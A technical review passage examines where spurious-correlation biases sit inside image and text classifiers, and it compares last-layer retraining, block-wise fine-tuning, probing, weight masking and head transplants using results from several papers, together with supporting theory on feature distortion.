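Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, tried updating single layers to make a network fairer. Their layer-wise method directly optimises the fairness criterion, a score that equals the network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) if the measured bias is below 0.05, and zero otherwise.

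Gradient descent can't maximise this score, because the bias measure depends on yes-or-no decisions and so doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Savani and colleagues instead used a search method that proposes new weights for one layer, measures the score and uses the results to choose the next proposal. They ran it on each layer separately, keeping the others at their original weights, and chose the change that scored highest on validation data. Searching several layers together was possible in principle but took too long.

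This procedure is close to an experiment on depth, since it compares every layer on the same task. But Savani and colleagues report only the best layer's score and not which layer it was, so we can't tell from the results whether the best layer was more often a late one than an early one.

The method was unreliable on a large network. For a ResNet-18 trained to classify whether celebrities looked young, with skin tone as the protected attribute, the balanced accuracy of the chosen network was 76.2%, 88.9% and 75.0% from three random starts. Adversarial fine-tuning, which can change the whole network, gave between 90.5% and 91.7%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating more layers, because the adversarial method also trains a second network to estimate the bias, which lets it use gradient descent. In addition, only the final layers of the original networks had been trained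 on faces, on top of frozen ImageNet features, so some of the advantage of adversarial fine-tuning may have come from learning better features for faces, which would help with or without any bias.

Savani and colleagues also asked whether the same weights cause the bias in every network. They trained ten networks of the same design, made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each, and fitted a linear model that predicted the resulting bias from the changes. In each network, a small share of the weights had most of the effect. These weights differed between networks, and Savani and colleagues conclude that one can't know before training which weights will contribute to bias.

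This is weaker evidence about layers than it may seem. Two networks can do the same calculation with their units in a different order, so comparing individual weights would find differences even if the same layer was responsible in both. The linear models also had little data. Ten layers of 32 units have more than 9,000 weights, and 1,000 random changes are too few to estimate each weight's effect precisely, so estimation error alone would make the ten sets of weights look different. Adding up the effects within each layer before comparing networks would have avoided the first problem and reduced the second.

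In the same paper, Savani and colleagues also trained a network from ten random starts on each of three datasets. On a bank-marketing dataset, accuracy averaged 90.1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, while one measure of bias between age groups averaged 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.027. Bias can therefore vary much more than accuracy between runs that differ only in their random start, which matters for any comparison of depths. The FMD comparison included no repeated runs, so its ranking by bias is even less certain than its ranking by accuracy.

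### Moving a debiased head to another network

If bias were entirely in the head, a good head should keep its benefits in a new network. *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (Lee and Lee, 2023) tested something close to this in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". For images, the teacher was a ResNet-50 trained with Group DRO, and the student was a ResNet-18. Lee and Lee copied the teacher's head into the student, froze it, and trained the rest of the student to reproduce the teacher's penultimate features on the biased training images. Since the student has fewer features than the teacher, they added a small trainable module to convert one set into the other.

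The table compares this transplant with ordinary distillation, where the student has its own head and learns to match the teacher's predictions. In two rows, Lee and Lee also gave 50 times the usual weight to training images that a separate biased network had misclassified.

| Student network | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 84.9% | 84.4% |
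| Ordinary distillation, extra weight on mistakes | 86.3% | 89.1% |
| Transplanted head | 71.4% | 89.0% |
| Transplanted head, extra weight on mistakes | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| Teacher, for comparison | 90.8% | 90.7% |

On Waterbirds, the transplanted head was 19 points worse in the student than in the teacher. The head's weights were the same, so the difference must come from the features it received. The student had learned to imitate the teacher mainly on birds in their usual places, and apparently imitated it poorly elsewhere. Giving more weight to the examples the biased network got wrong added 16 points without changing the head. On CelebA, the transplanted head worked well without this extra weight, but so did an ordinary head with it.

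The results for text are also mixed. The transplant alone raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 64.1% on MultiNLI and made no difference on CivilComments. These results don't isolate the effect of the head, because with the transplant the student also learns to match the teacher's features instead of its predictions.

Lee and Lee ran another experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the features. They kept the transplanted head but trained the student to match the teacher's features on ImageNet photographs, which have no artificial link between birds and backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 71.4% to 82.1%, although the student was trained on none of the Waterbirds training images. On CelebA it fell from 89.0% to 80.6%, perhaps because a student learns less about faces from general photographs. On each dataset the head stayed the same, and changing the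 images used to train the earlier layers changed worst-group accuracy by more than eight points. A head is debiased only for a particular set of features, and distilling those features from biased data can bring the errors back.

### Updating more layers in recent work

Most of these experiments compare updating one part of a network with updating another part or the whole network. Fewer test how many layers to update, and the closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 each differ from the FMD comparison in an important way.

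*AIM-Fair* (2025) has the most useful numbers for bias because they are averages over ten random starts. It fine-tunes a biased ResNet-18 on balanced sets of faces made by an image generator. The first two tasks in the table use CelebA and predict whether a person is smiling, with gender as the protected attribute in one and age in the other. The third uses the UTKFace dataset and predicts gender, with ethnicity as the protected attribute. The figures are worst-group accuracies on real photographs.

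| Layers updated | Smiling, by gender | Smiling, by age | Gender, by ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| Last layer | 77.4% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| Best single block | 80.6% | 87.3% | 83.1% |
| All except one block | 83.5% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| All | 82.7% | 86.0% | 83.0% |

On every task, updating part of the network beats updating only the last layer, and beats updating the whole network by 0.6 to 1.3 points. But the two middle rows report the best of several choices of block, while the last row had no such choice. Picking the best of several nearly equal results could by itself produce a gap of this size.

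By contrast, the equalised odds gap generally falls as more of the network is updated. For smiling and gender, the gap between men and women is 17.5 points when only the last layer is updated, 12.5 with the best single block, 7.0 with all but one block and 6.8 with the whole network. The gap for smiling and age also keeps falling. Only the third task has a slight rise at the end, from 4.8 to 5.4. As in the FMD comparison, the best depth depends on the measure.

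Updating only the last layer gave the worst results of all the updates in all three tasks, whereas it gave the best results in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. The amount of data may explain the difference. *AIM-Fair* uses as many artificial images as there are real training images. For CelebA that is 20,000, or 50 times the 400 that Lee and colleagues used, so a larger update has less risk of overfitting. Another possible reason is that artificial faces differ from photographs in ways unrelated to bias, and a new last layer can't adjust the features to those differences. Updating a random selection of the weights gave 82.2%, 85.5% and 83.5% on the three tasks (again the best of several attempts), close to the results for updating the whole network. The method that *AIM-Fair* proposes, which picks weights by comparing gradients on real and artificial images, scored one to two points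 higher than the random selection.

Results on medical images don't favour one depth either. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a method that tunes only the last layer with several that tune the whole network, using five splits of the data. In one set of skin images, the equalised-odds gap for skin tone fell from 0.159 to 0.113 with the last-layer method and to 0.123 with the best whole-network method. In one set of chest X-rays, the gap for age rose from 0.051 to 0.056 with the last-layer method and fell to 0.044 with the best whole-network method. Most of these differences are no larger than the standard deviations. The methods also come from different papers, so they may differ in more than depth.

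Updating more layers can also make almost no difference. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a twelve-layer image network in which one component of layer 8 responds to annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. This component drove the network's behaviour on 123 test images. It still affected 122 of them after the last two layers and the classifier were fine-tuned, and 121 after all twelve layers were. Fine-tuning the last two layers left the component itself unchanged, because layer 8 comes before them. Fine-tuning all twelve could have changed it, but the X-rays used for fine-tuning still had the annotations, which still helped to predict the label, so nothing in training discouraged the response to them.

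In experiments that don't involve bias, accuracy only sometimes rises and then falls as more layers are tuned. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a transformer on two kinds of image that came from different sources than the training data. On satellite photographs from Africa, accuracy was 36.9% after tuning the last layer, 44.9% after tuning the last three and 38.9% after tuning all layers. On tissue samples from a new hospital, accuracy instead fell and then rose, with 90.1% for the last layer, 87.5% for the last three and 92.3% for all layers. These figures are averages of three runs on at most 100 target images, with standard deviations of up to five percentage points.

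*MMDG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for networks that combine several types of input and must work in unfamiliar settings, comes closest to a sweep over depth. It unfreezes the last one, two, three or four stages of a network under two training frameworks. With one framework, accuracy peaks at 67.9% with two stages and drops to 66.8% with three or four. With the other, it changes by less than a point, from 66.3% with one stage to 66.9% with four. These changes are far smaller than the drops of nine and thirteen points between two and three layers in the FMD comparison at its higher bias ratios. Neither experiment uses influence functions or tries to remove a bias, so the cause of those larger drops remains unknown.

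## Measurements of what each layer carries

Retraining experiments show which changes repair a network's output. Researchers can also measure what each layer contains without changing the network. If a bias builds up towards the end of a network, a classifier attached to an earlier layer should be less biased than one attached to a later layer.

### Fitting a probe to each layer

Researchers can fit a linear probe to the output of each layer to predict either the label, such as hair colour, or the spurious feature, such as gender. They can then see how accuracy changes with depth.

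A probe can detect features that the network does not use. Testing whether the network uses a feature requires changing the network's activations and checking whether the output changes, as causal tracing does in language models.

In a simple chain, each layer works only from the previous layer's output, so it can lose information about the image but cannot add any. Probe accuracy still often rises at later layers because those layers rearrange the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. If a probe predicts gender more accurately from the seventh layer than from the third, the information was already in the third layer in some form.

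### Classifiers built on earlier layers

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) fitted a linear probe to each layer to predict the label, kept the best probe and used it in place of the later layers. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used ResNet-50s that Kirichenko and colleagues had trained in the standard way. They also used a ResNet-18 trained on MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with more than one misleading cue.

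The classifiers learned either from the original biased training set or from group-balanced held-out data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiCelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 74.9% | 46.9% | – |
| New head, original training data | 79.4% | 56.0% | 20.8% |
| Best earlier layer, original training data | 87.1% | 82.0% | 46.0% |
| New head, balanced data | 92.9% | 88.6% | 76.4% |
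| Best earlier layer, balanced data | 93.0% | 89.7% | 79.6% |

With the original training data, moving the classifier to an earlier layer raised worst-group accuracy by about 8 points on Waterbirds and 25 or 26 on the other two datasets. With balanced data, the gains were only 0.1, 1.1 and 3.2 points. A separate layer-by-layer comparison on Waterbirds, with settings chosen on the test data, gave 93.9% for the penultimate features and 94.0% for the layer before them. The penultimate features therefore contain nearly everything a classifier needs, but a classifier fitted to biased data is more likely to misuse them.

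Earlier layers also helped when balanced data were scarce. With 3% or less of the available balanced data, their advantage was 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA.

Uselis and Oh used shifted validation data to choose the layer, learning rate and penalty, even for the classifiers fitted to the original training data. Without such data, there would be little reason to choose an early layer, because accuracy on the original mix of images generally rises with depth. Picking the best of several layers also inflates the result a little, though not by 26 points.

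Vision transformers gained much less from using an earlier layer. With plentiful shifted data, a transformer's best earlier layer beat its last by 1.1 points on coloured digits, compared with 16.8 for a ResNet. On two sets of corrupted photographs, the transformer's differences were +1.3 and −0.2 points. These transformer tests did not include Waterbirds or CelebA.

### An averaging step counted as a layer

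The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence about depth than it seems. Uselis and Oh count eight layers in a ResNet before the head. The seventh is the last block of convolutions, and the eighth only averages that block's output over all positions in the image. Their feature counts for a ResNet-18 on small images fit this description, with 2,048 at layer 7 and 512 at layer 8.

The averaging step between layers 7 and 8 has no weights, so training can't store a bias in it. But with the original training data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% at layer 7 to 79.4% at layer 8. So nearly all of the gain from using an earlier layer comes from skipping the averaging.

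One likely reason is that layer 7's output preserves where each feature occurs, so a classifier can give more weight to the middle of the picture, where the bird often is, than to the edges. In a ResNet-50, the classifier also has 49 times as many input values.

To test whether the number of features explains their results, Uselis and Oh compressed the features from each of four ResNet-18 layers to 512 numbers. The layers' ranking by accuracy stayed the same. But this test used corrupted photographs with no misleading cue, so it doesn't rule out that the number of features affects results on Waterbirds.

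CelebA is better evidence that depth matters. A classifier trained on layer 5 with the original training data reached 80.6%, and two blocks of trained weights lie between that layer and the averaging step. Something in those blocks makes a classifier fitted to biased data more likely to rely on gender.

This could happen even if the blocks hadn't learned a bias. Hair colour is a simple visual property that early layers can represent, while recognising gender probably takes more processing. Probing the same layers of a network trained on group-balanced faces would help separate these explanations, but Uselis and Oh don't report such a control.

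### Distances between training and test examples

To explain why earlier layers do better, Uselis and Oh suggest that they are less sensitive to shifts in the data. They measure this separately for each group g. Let r_l(x) be the output of layer l for image x. The average squared distance between two sets of images is

dist_l(D₁, D₂) = (1 / (|D₁| |D₂|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖r_l(xᵢ) − r_l(xⱼ)‖²,

where xᵢ comes from D₁ and xⱼ from D₂. The sensitivity score is

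sens_l = | 1 − dist_l(train_g, test_g) / dist_l(train_g, train_g) |.

A score of zero means the group's test images are, on average, as far from its training images as the training images are from each other. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, the scores were highest for minority groups at the penultimate layer and much lower at earlier layers. Majority groups showed less separation at every layer.

The score compares two sets of blond men that differ mainly in that the network trained on one of them. A high score is therefore better evidence of memorisation than of reliance on gender, even though the result looks like a bias that builds up late. Uselis and Oh also suggest memorisation as a reason why the last layer does poorly.

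The score can also rise because the training images cluster tightly, even if the test images haven't drifted. Suppose a layer outputs one number per image, with the same average for both sets but a variance of 0.1 for training images and 0.5 for test images. The average squared distance is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 between the sets and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 within the training set, so the score is |1 − 0.6/0.2| = 2.

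Memorisation may still be connected to reliance on a biased feature. A network that predicts hair colour from gender misclassifies blond men, and it can reduce its training loss by memorising the few in its training data. The memorisation measured in the penultimate layer would then be a consequence of the bias, which could have begun in an earlier layer.

### A gain without better balance

In the table above, refitting the head on the original training data raised worst-group accuracy by 4.5 points on Waterbirds and 9.1 on CelebA. This is puzzling because Hill and colleagues found no real gain unless the new head's data were better balanced. Uselis and Oh note the improvement but do not explain it.

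The choice of settings may explain some of the result. Nine combinations of learning rate and penalty were tried for the new head, and one was chosen using shifted validation data. This can select a head that relies less on the misleading cue, even though every head trains on the same biased images. Choosing the settings by average accuracy on the original mix would test this.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the linear classifier is fitted. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) notes that stochastic gradient descent can lead to very different solutions, some with higher worst-group accuracy.

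*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) rotates and rescales the features before fitting the classifier, so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Without whitening, a penalty on large weights favours directions in which the features vary a lot, because small weights are enough there. After whitening, the classifier relied on directions with much less variance in the original features. This helps if the background accounts for more of the variation than the bird does. The validation data in these experiments had the same spurious correlation as the training data, so a balanced validation set can't explain the improvement.

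These results are compatible with Hill and colleagues' finding if it applies only to new heads fitted in the ordinary way. Fitting a head differently to the same biased data can work somewhat better, though on CelebA it still does far worse than fitting one to balanced data.

### Training some blocks on biased data and others on clean data

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each layer contributes to a network's errors, which probing doesn't show, by training different parts of a network on different data. They divided each network into six blocks, the last of which was the head, and trained two networks in parallel. The first learned from clean data, in which the misleading cue didn't predict the label. The second shared some blocks with the first, and its other blocks learned from a skewed version of the data. They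 also ran the reverse experiment, starting from a network trained on skewed data.

In the most skewed version, 127 of every 128 images followed the cue. On clean Waterbirds test images, a ResNet-18 trained entirely on clean data had an error of 2.1%, and one trained entirely on skewed data had an error of 18.2%. On CelebA, the errors were 5.9% and 19.4%. The next table adds together the published figures for the relevant blocks and gives each result as a share of the extra error from skewed training.

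| ResNet-18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Extra error removed by training only the head on clean data | 67.0% | 80.2% |
| Extra error removed by training the head and the block before it on clean data | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| Extra error caused by training only the head on skewed data | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Extra error caused by training the head and the block before it on skewed data | 35.8% | 70.7% |

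Putting a clean head on skewed features removes most of the extra error, but putting a skewed head on clean features causes very little. Most of the bias therefore depends on what skewed training did to the feature extractor, even though changing the head can largely repair it. This is direct evidence that a bias need not be in the head just because a new head removes it.

The second row also shows a clear benefit from changing more than the head, while deeper changes add little. But unlike in last-layer retraining, the clean blocks were trained alongside the skewed ones from the start of fine-tuning and with plenty of clean data. With only a few hundred balanced images, updating more than the head could still overfit.

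According to Tsoy and Konstantinov, earlier blocks encode the spurious feature and later ones "forget" the core feature. "Forgetting" here means the extra error that remains when the later blocks train on clean data. They attribute most of it to the head, which means that a head trained on clean data can still recover much of the accuracy.

Where the encoding happens depends on the cue. Gender in CelebA seems to be encoded late, with 64.5% of the encoding arising in the block just before the head of the ResNet-18. This fits the success of the earlier-layer classifiers on the same dataset. For a digit added as a watermark to the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, about 85% arose before that block. In a small vision transformer, about 80% of the watermark encoding arose in the second and third of the six blocks. On Waterbirds, the encoding was spread more widely.

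No single block accounted for the whole effect. In the ResNet-18 with watermarks, keeping only the fifth block clean removed 66.0% of the extra error, and keeping only the fourth clean removed 46.1%. These add up to more than 100% because both changes interrupt some of the same processing. The measurements helped predict which layers to freeze or train at a different speed, but did not predict the effect of changing the penalty on large weights.

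### Subnetworks that rely less on the misleading cue

A network can also become less biased when researchers remove some of its weights and leave the rest unchanged. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, gave each weight wᵢ in the feature extractor an adjustable gate mᵢ. By the end of training, the gate either keeps the weight or sets it to zero. The gates learn from unbiased data by minimising

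J = L(y, ŷ) + γ I(b, b̂),

where L is the loss on the label y and b̂ is a probe's guess at the biased attribute b from the penultimate features. The mutual information I measures how much the guess reveals about the attribute, and γ sets how much this counts.

In Biased-MNIST, the misleading cue is the background colour, which here matched the digit in 99% of the training images. Chance accuracy for the probe is 10% on that dataset and 50% on CelebA.

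| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Probe before | Probe after | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased-MNIST | 88.5% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 15.7% | 46.5% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 80.4% | 87.1% | 72.2% | 50.0% | 49.1% |
| CelebA, glasses | 98.4% | 98.6% | 50.0% | 48.7% | 46.6% |

The head kept its original weights throughout, so on CelebA hair colour, researchers can repair the output by changing either the head or the feature extractor alone.

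Nahon and colleagues report that the removed weights were spread over all the gated layers for CelebA. For Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the misleading cue is a type of image damage such as fog, the removed weights were mostly in the first few layers. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that tuning the first block works best for corrupted images.

On CelebA, however, the masks are a poor guide to where the bias is. For glasses, the method removed almost half the weights even though the probe was already at chance and accuracy barely changed, so many of the removed weights evidently have little to do with gender. The positions of the removed weights are more informative for Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the method removed only a few per cent.

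Making an attribute unreadable can also damage the network. On digits with backgrounds split into two coloured halves, Nahon and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst group from 7.7% to 35.9%, but average accuracy across the groups fell from 58.9% to 36.4%.

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, removed the need for unbiased training data. Their method, BISE, gates whole neurons or filters and learns the gates from the biased training set, giving rare groups more weight. A ResNet-18 needs 3,840 gates for its 11 million weights. Accuracy on an unbiased CelebA test set rose from 76.5% to 89.7%, and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose from 59.6% to 80.4%. The paper reports the total share of the network removed, but not how much was removed from each layer.

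Most of BISE's benefit came from the group weights, which balance the data, rather than the information penalty, which is meant to remove the cue. On Biased-MNIST, gates trained with neither gave 91.9% accuracy. Adding only the group weights raised accuracy to 96.0%, adding only the penalty lowered it to 91.1%, and using both gave 96.1%. Balancing the data also mattered more than removing the cue when training a new head.

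Masking also fails when the original network has learned too little about the core feature. When colour matched the digit in 99.9% of training images, BISE raised accuracy only from 10.0% to 15.7%. Even with unbiased data, Nahon and colleagues' method reached 22.3%. Fine-tuning the weights BISE kept raised accuracy to 60.5%, which suggests the network needed new features.

### Probing for the cue before and after a repair

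A more direct experiment would probe every layer for gender or background before and after debiasing. Researchers do not seem to have published this comparison for the methods discussed here. It would not be useful for last-layer retraining, which leaves those layers unchanged, but could be informative for methods that change the feature extractor.

*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024) studies how a convolutional network encodes bias layer by layer, using synthetic brain scans with known disease and bias effects. Such data would suit a before-and-after comparison because the researchers know which differences they added.

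Existing probes from before and after debiasing cover only the final features. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained new probes to read background colour from those features, using images in which colour and digit were unrelated. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 82.1% after BISE, still far above the 10% expected by chance. The network had become much less biased but kept most of the colour information.

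This is also a reason to be cautious about the near-chance probe accuracy that Nahon and colleagues report. They trained those probes alongside gates that were being trained to make the probes fail, so a new probe might recover more information.

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tested a method that replaces the 100 features, out of 512, most associated with race, gender or age. The accuracy of probes for these attributes changed even less, falling by under one percentage point. The information was spread across many more features than the method replaced.

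Other researchers test what a network uses by changing its internal numbers. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) identifies attention heads that carry a spurious feature in CLIP, a network trained on images and text, and replaces their outputs with averages over the dataset. (An attention head is a component that combines information from different parts of an image, unrelated to the classifier's head.)

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) suppresses selected directions in the features of a frozen image classifier. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. On CelebA, the suppressed directions correlated only weakly with the gender labels, so probing every layer for gender could still miss part of what the network relies on.

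## Theory of why a shallow update can suffice and a deeper one can hurt

These measurements don't explain why updating two layers might give higher accuracy than updating one or three, but theory offers several possible reasons. The simplest case is a new head trained on frozen features.

### What a new head needs

When the features are frozen, each example's score is a weighted sum of fixed numbers. The logistic loss is a convex function of that score, so the total loss is convex in the head's weights, and any local minimum is also a global minimum. With a penalty on the squared weights, exactly one head minimizes the penalized loss, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point if it runs for long enough. If a fully fitted head still fails, the cause is the features, the examples or the penalty. The influence formulas of Chen and colleagues rely on the same convexity.

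Convexity guarantees that retraining can find the best head for the retraining examples, but that head may still use the misleading cue. Removing the bias also requires that some weighted sum of the features separate the classes within every group, and that the cue not predict the label in the retraining examples.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, use a simple model that shows why the second condition matters. In their training data, the label y equals a core signal plus noise with variance η_c², and the cue equals y plus noise with variance η_s². Wrong labels are one source of core noise, and birds on unusual backgrounds are a source of noise in the cue. The linear predictor with the lowest average squared error gives the core signal a weight of

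α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

and gives the cue the remaining 1 − α. If the variances are 0.1 for the core noise and 0.4 for the cue's noise, α is 0.8, so the best predictor puts a fifth of its weight on the cue. It ignores the cue only when the core feature has no noise. On skewed data, then, a head can rely on the background without any failure of training. Once the retraining data break the link, the cue is pure noise and its best weight is zero.

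### Changes at the input and changes at the output

Lee and colleagues support their experiments on tuning single blocks with two propositions about a small network that computes vᵀφ(Bx). Here B is the first layer's weight matrix, v is the head, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network starts with no error on the source data.

In the first proposition, the target inputs are the source inputs multiplied by an invertible matrix A, as in some kinds of blur, and the labels stay the same. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly, but a new head may not be able to undo it. For example, suppose every hidden unit used to receive a positive number, and A reverses the sign of every input. Every unit now receives a negative number, which φ turns into zero, so any head outputs zero.

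In the second proposition, the inputs stay the same and every label is multiplied by a number t. Multiplying the head by t solves this. Changing only the first layer may not, because if t is −1 and all the head's weights are positive, no choice of B can produce a negative output. (The main text misprints this result as saying that the first layer can reach zero loss, but the appendix has it right.)

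Both propositions are about which solutions exist. They don't cover how many examples a network needs to find a solution, or whether gradient descent will find one.

Reversing the labels of CIFAR-10 is close to the second proposition, but a spurious correlation is different. A waterbird on land has the same label in the skewed and balanced data, and only its frequency differs. The head has to change the ratio between its weights, and multiplying them all by the same number can't do that. In the two-feature network with weights of 1 and 2, multiplying the head by t gives a waterbird on water a score of 3t and a waterbird on land a score of −t, so the two scores can't both be positive.

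The head can still correct the bias by reweighting the features, so the first half of the proposition has a counterpart for spurious correlations. The second half doesn't carry over to this network, because an earlier layer can also correct the bias by shrinking the background feature. The propositions therefore give no general reason to prefer updating the last layer for this kind of bias.

### How updating every layer can cause forgetting

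Lee and colleagues also prove a theorem about a two-layer network without φ. In the theorem, half of the target data resemble the source data, the other half vary in new directions, and the correct labelling rule is the same throughout. They construct a case with few target examples in which tuning only the first layer almost certainly reaches zero error on the whole target distribution, while tuning both layers does not, no matter when training stops.

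Their proof builds on an effect called feature distortion, which Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed for a good pretrained feature extractor with a new, random head. It works as follows:

1. The gradient for the first layer is a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs never vary in some direction, the features for that direction don't change.
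2. The features for the other directions do change, to fit the training examples.
3. The head changes at the same time, and it applies to all the features.
4. The new head suits the changed features. For inputs in the uncovered directions, it multiplies features that have stayed the same, and the output can be wrong.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs and a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which the head multiplies by v. Training starts with b₁ = b₂ = 1 and v = 2, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with a correct output of 1. Since x₂ is zero, b₂ gets no gradient. When gradient descent updates both layers in very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of 4 − 1 = 3. Training ends when v × b₁ = 1, which gives v ≈ 1.82 and b₁ ≈ 0.55.

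| Layers updated | b₁ | b₂ | v | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Last | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 | 1 | 1.82 |

All three updates fit the training example perfectly and differ only on the unseen input (0, 1). If the correct output there is 1, the original features were right and only the head was wrong, so updating the last layer gives the right answer. Kumar and colleagues study this case. If the correct output is 2, the head was right and b₁ was wrong, so updating the first layer gives the right answer, as in the theorem by Lee and colleagues. Updating both layers gives the wrong answer in either case.

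The theorem therefore supports freezing whichever parts of the network were already right, and these need not include the feature extractor. In the proof's single-feature setting, training only a new head would also fail, because the head is a single multiplier and can't correct the new directions without making the old ones wrong.

### Fitting the head first

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to fit the head while the features are frozen, then fine-tune the whole network. In the example with a correct output of 1, fitting the head first gives v = 1, so the loss is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. They prove that this works when the pretrained features are perfect. They have no such guarantee for imperfect features, so they tested it on real images.

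| Method | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| New head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| New head, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

These are averages over six datasets for the familiar data and ten for the shifted data. The shifts include satellite images from other continents and drawings in place of photographs, but none of the training sets was deliberately biased.

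Overfitting could produce the same pattern, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison, using the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and when to stop training. Full fine-tuning rose to only 61.3%, while training only the new head reached 67.1%. Training for too long therefore can't explain most of the gap. The training sets also had at least 20,000 images, far more than most of the debiasing experiments use.

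Fine-tuning on Living-17, the dataset of animal classes, moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The features of shifted images moved less, as expected, but still 89% as far as those of familiar images. In the theory, features in directions the training data doesn't cover don't move at all. Fitting the head before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001.

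Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, got less uniform results. For networks adapted to CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning beat training only a new head on both shifted test sets, including one on which Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite. Fitting the head before fine-tuning the whole network gave the best average rank for accuracy, but not for resistance to adversarial images or for calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy).

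Trivedi and colleagues argue that limiting distortion isn't enough because networks also tend to rely on simple features. If the first head uses a shortcut, a network that stays close to that head will probably keep the shortcut. For debiasing, the first head should therefore be fitted to balanced data.

### When standard training fails to learn the core feature

So far the frozen features have been good enough. Ye and colleagues also ask when training on skewed data produces such features. In their model, the learned features mix the core signal and the cue in proportions α and 1 − α. Retraining the head has to scale up the core signal, and this also scales up the useless cue.

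Suppose there is only one feature and the core signal has a variance of 1. With core noise of 0.1 and cue noise of 0.4, the feature is 80% core signal, and the best new head has a squared error about 0.02 above the unavoidable noise. Swapping the two noise levels makes the feature only 20% core signal and raises the extra error to about 0.62. Ignoring the feature would give an extra error of 1.

With more features, Ye and colleagues prove that the error after long training is at most 1 + η_c²/η_s² times the best possible error if the core noise is smaller than the cue's noise. When the core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound that can grow with the same ratio.

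They tested this by deliberately mislabeling some training images. With correct labels, training on Waterbirds before retraining the head gave worst-group accuracy 1.8 points higher than retraining the head on the original ImageNet features. With 10% of the labels wrong, it was 5.5 points lower. Training became harmful when 6% were wrong, just above the 5% of birds on unusual backgrounds. This matches the theory well, but the CelebA result doesn't. In CelebA, 6% of the images went against the cue, and the gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but didn't become a loss, even with 10% of the labels wrong.

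Ye and colleagues' own method freezes some features before training on the biased data. It takes the main directions of variation in the pretrained features, which it finds without using labels, and trains the remaining features in the usual way. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels wrong, this raised worst-group accuracy after head retraining from 87.6% to 92.4%. With correct labels it made almost no difference. (They used two groups, defined by background alone, so these figures aren't comparable with four-group results.)

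Noise is not the only obstacle. A cue can also be easier to compute than the core feature, as colour is easier than shape. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this with artificial data in which each feature is the product of several inputs, each +1 or −1. Products of more inputs are harder to learn. The network learns the easier cue first, and most examples then have a low loss and contribute little gradient. If a share p of the training examples follow the cue, the gradient towards the core feature shrinks by a factor of

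4p(1 − p).

This factor is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.19 when p is 0.95, 0.04 when p is 0.99 and zero when p is 1. The frozen features in the Colored MNIST experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues also got worse as the bias approached 100%. Even at 0.99, though, the networks in *Complexity Matters* slowly learned the core feature when given unlimited new examples. A limited dataset may run out of useful information before the network learns it.

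Qiu, Kuang and Goel also found that separate groups of neurons learned the cue and the core feature. The neurons for the cue usually kept their role after the network had learned the core feature, unless the correlation was weak. Their loss function explains why. Before the network has learned any of the core feature, the cue score that minimizes the loss is log(p/(1 − p)), or 2.9 when p is 0.95. As the score for the core feature grows, this best cue score falls only to half that value. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but the loss function printed there gives half.) With balanced data, p is 0.5 and the best cue score is zero from the start.

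Retraining the head on balanced data works in these networks by lowering the weights on the cue's neurons. This is possible because separate neurons carry the cue and the other feature. If the same neurons carried both in a fixed mixture, the head couldn't reduce the cue's influence without also reducing the other feature's. Qiu, Kuang and Goel assume this separation in their theory and say that proving it would be difficult.

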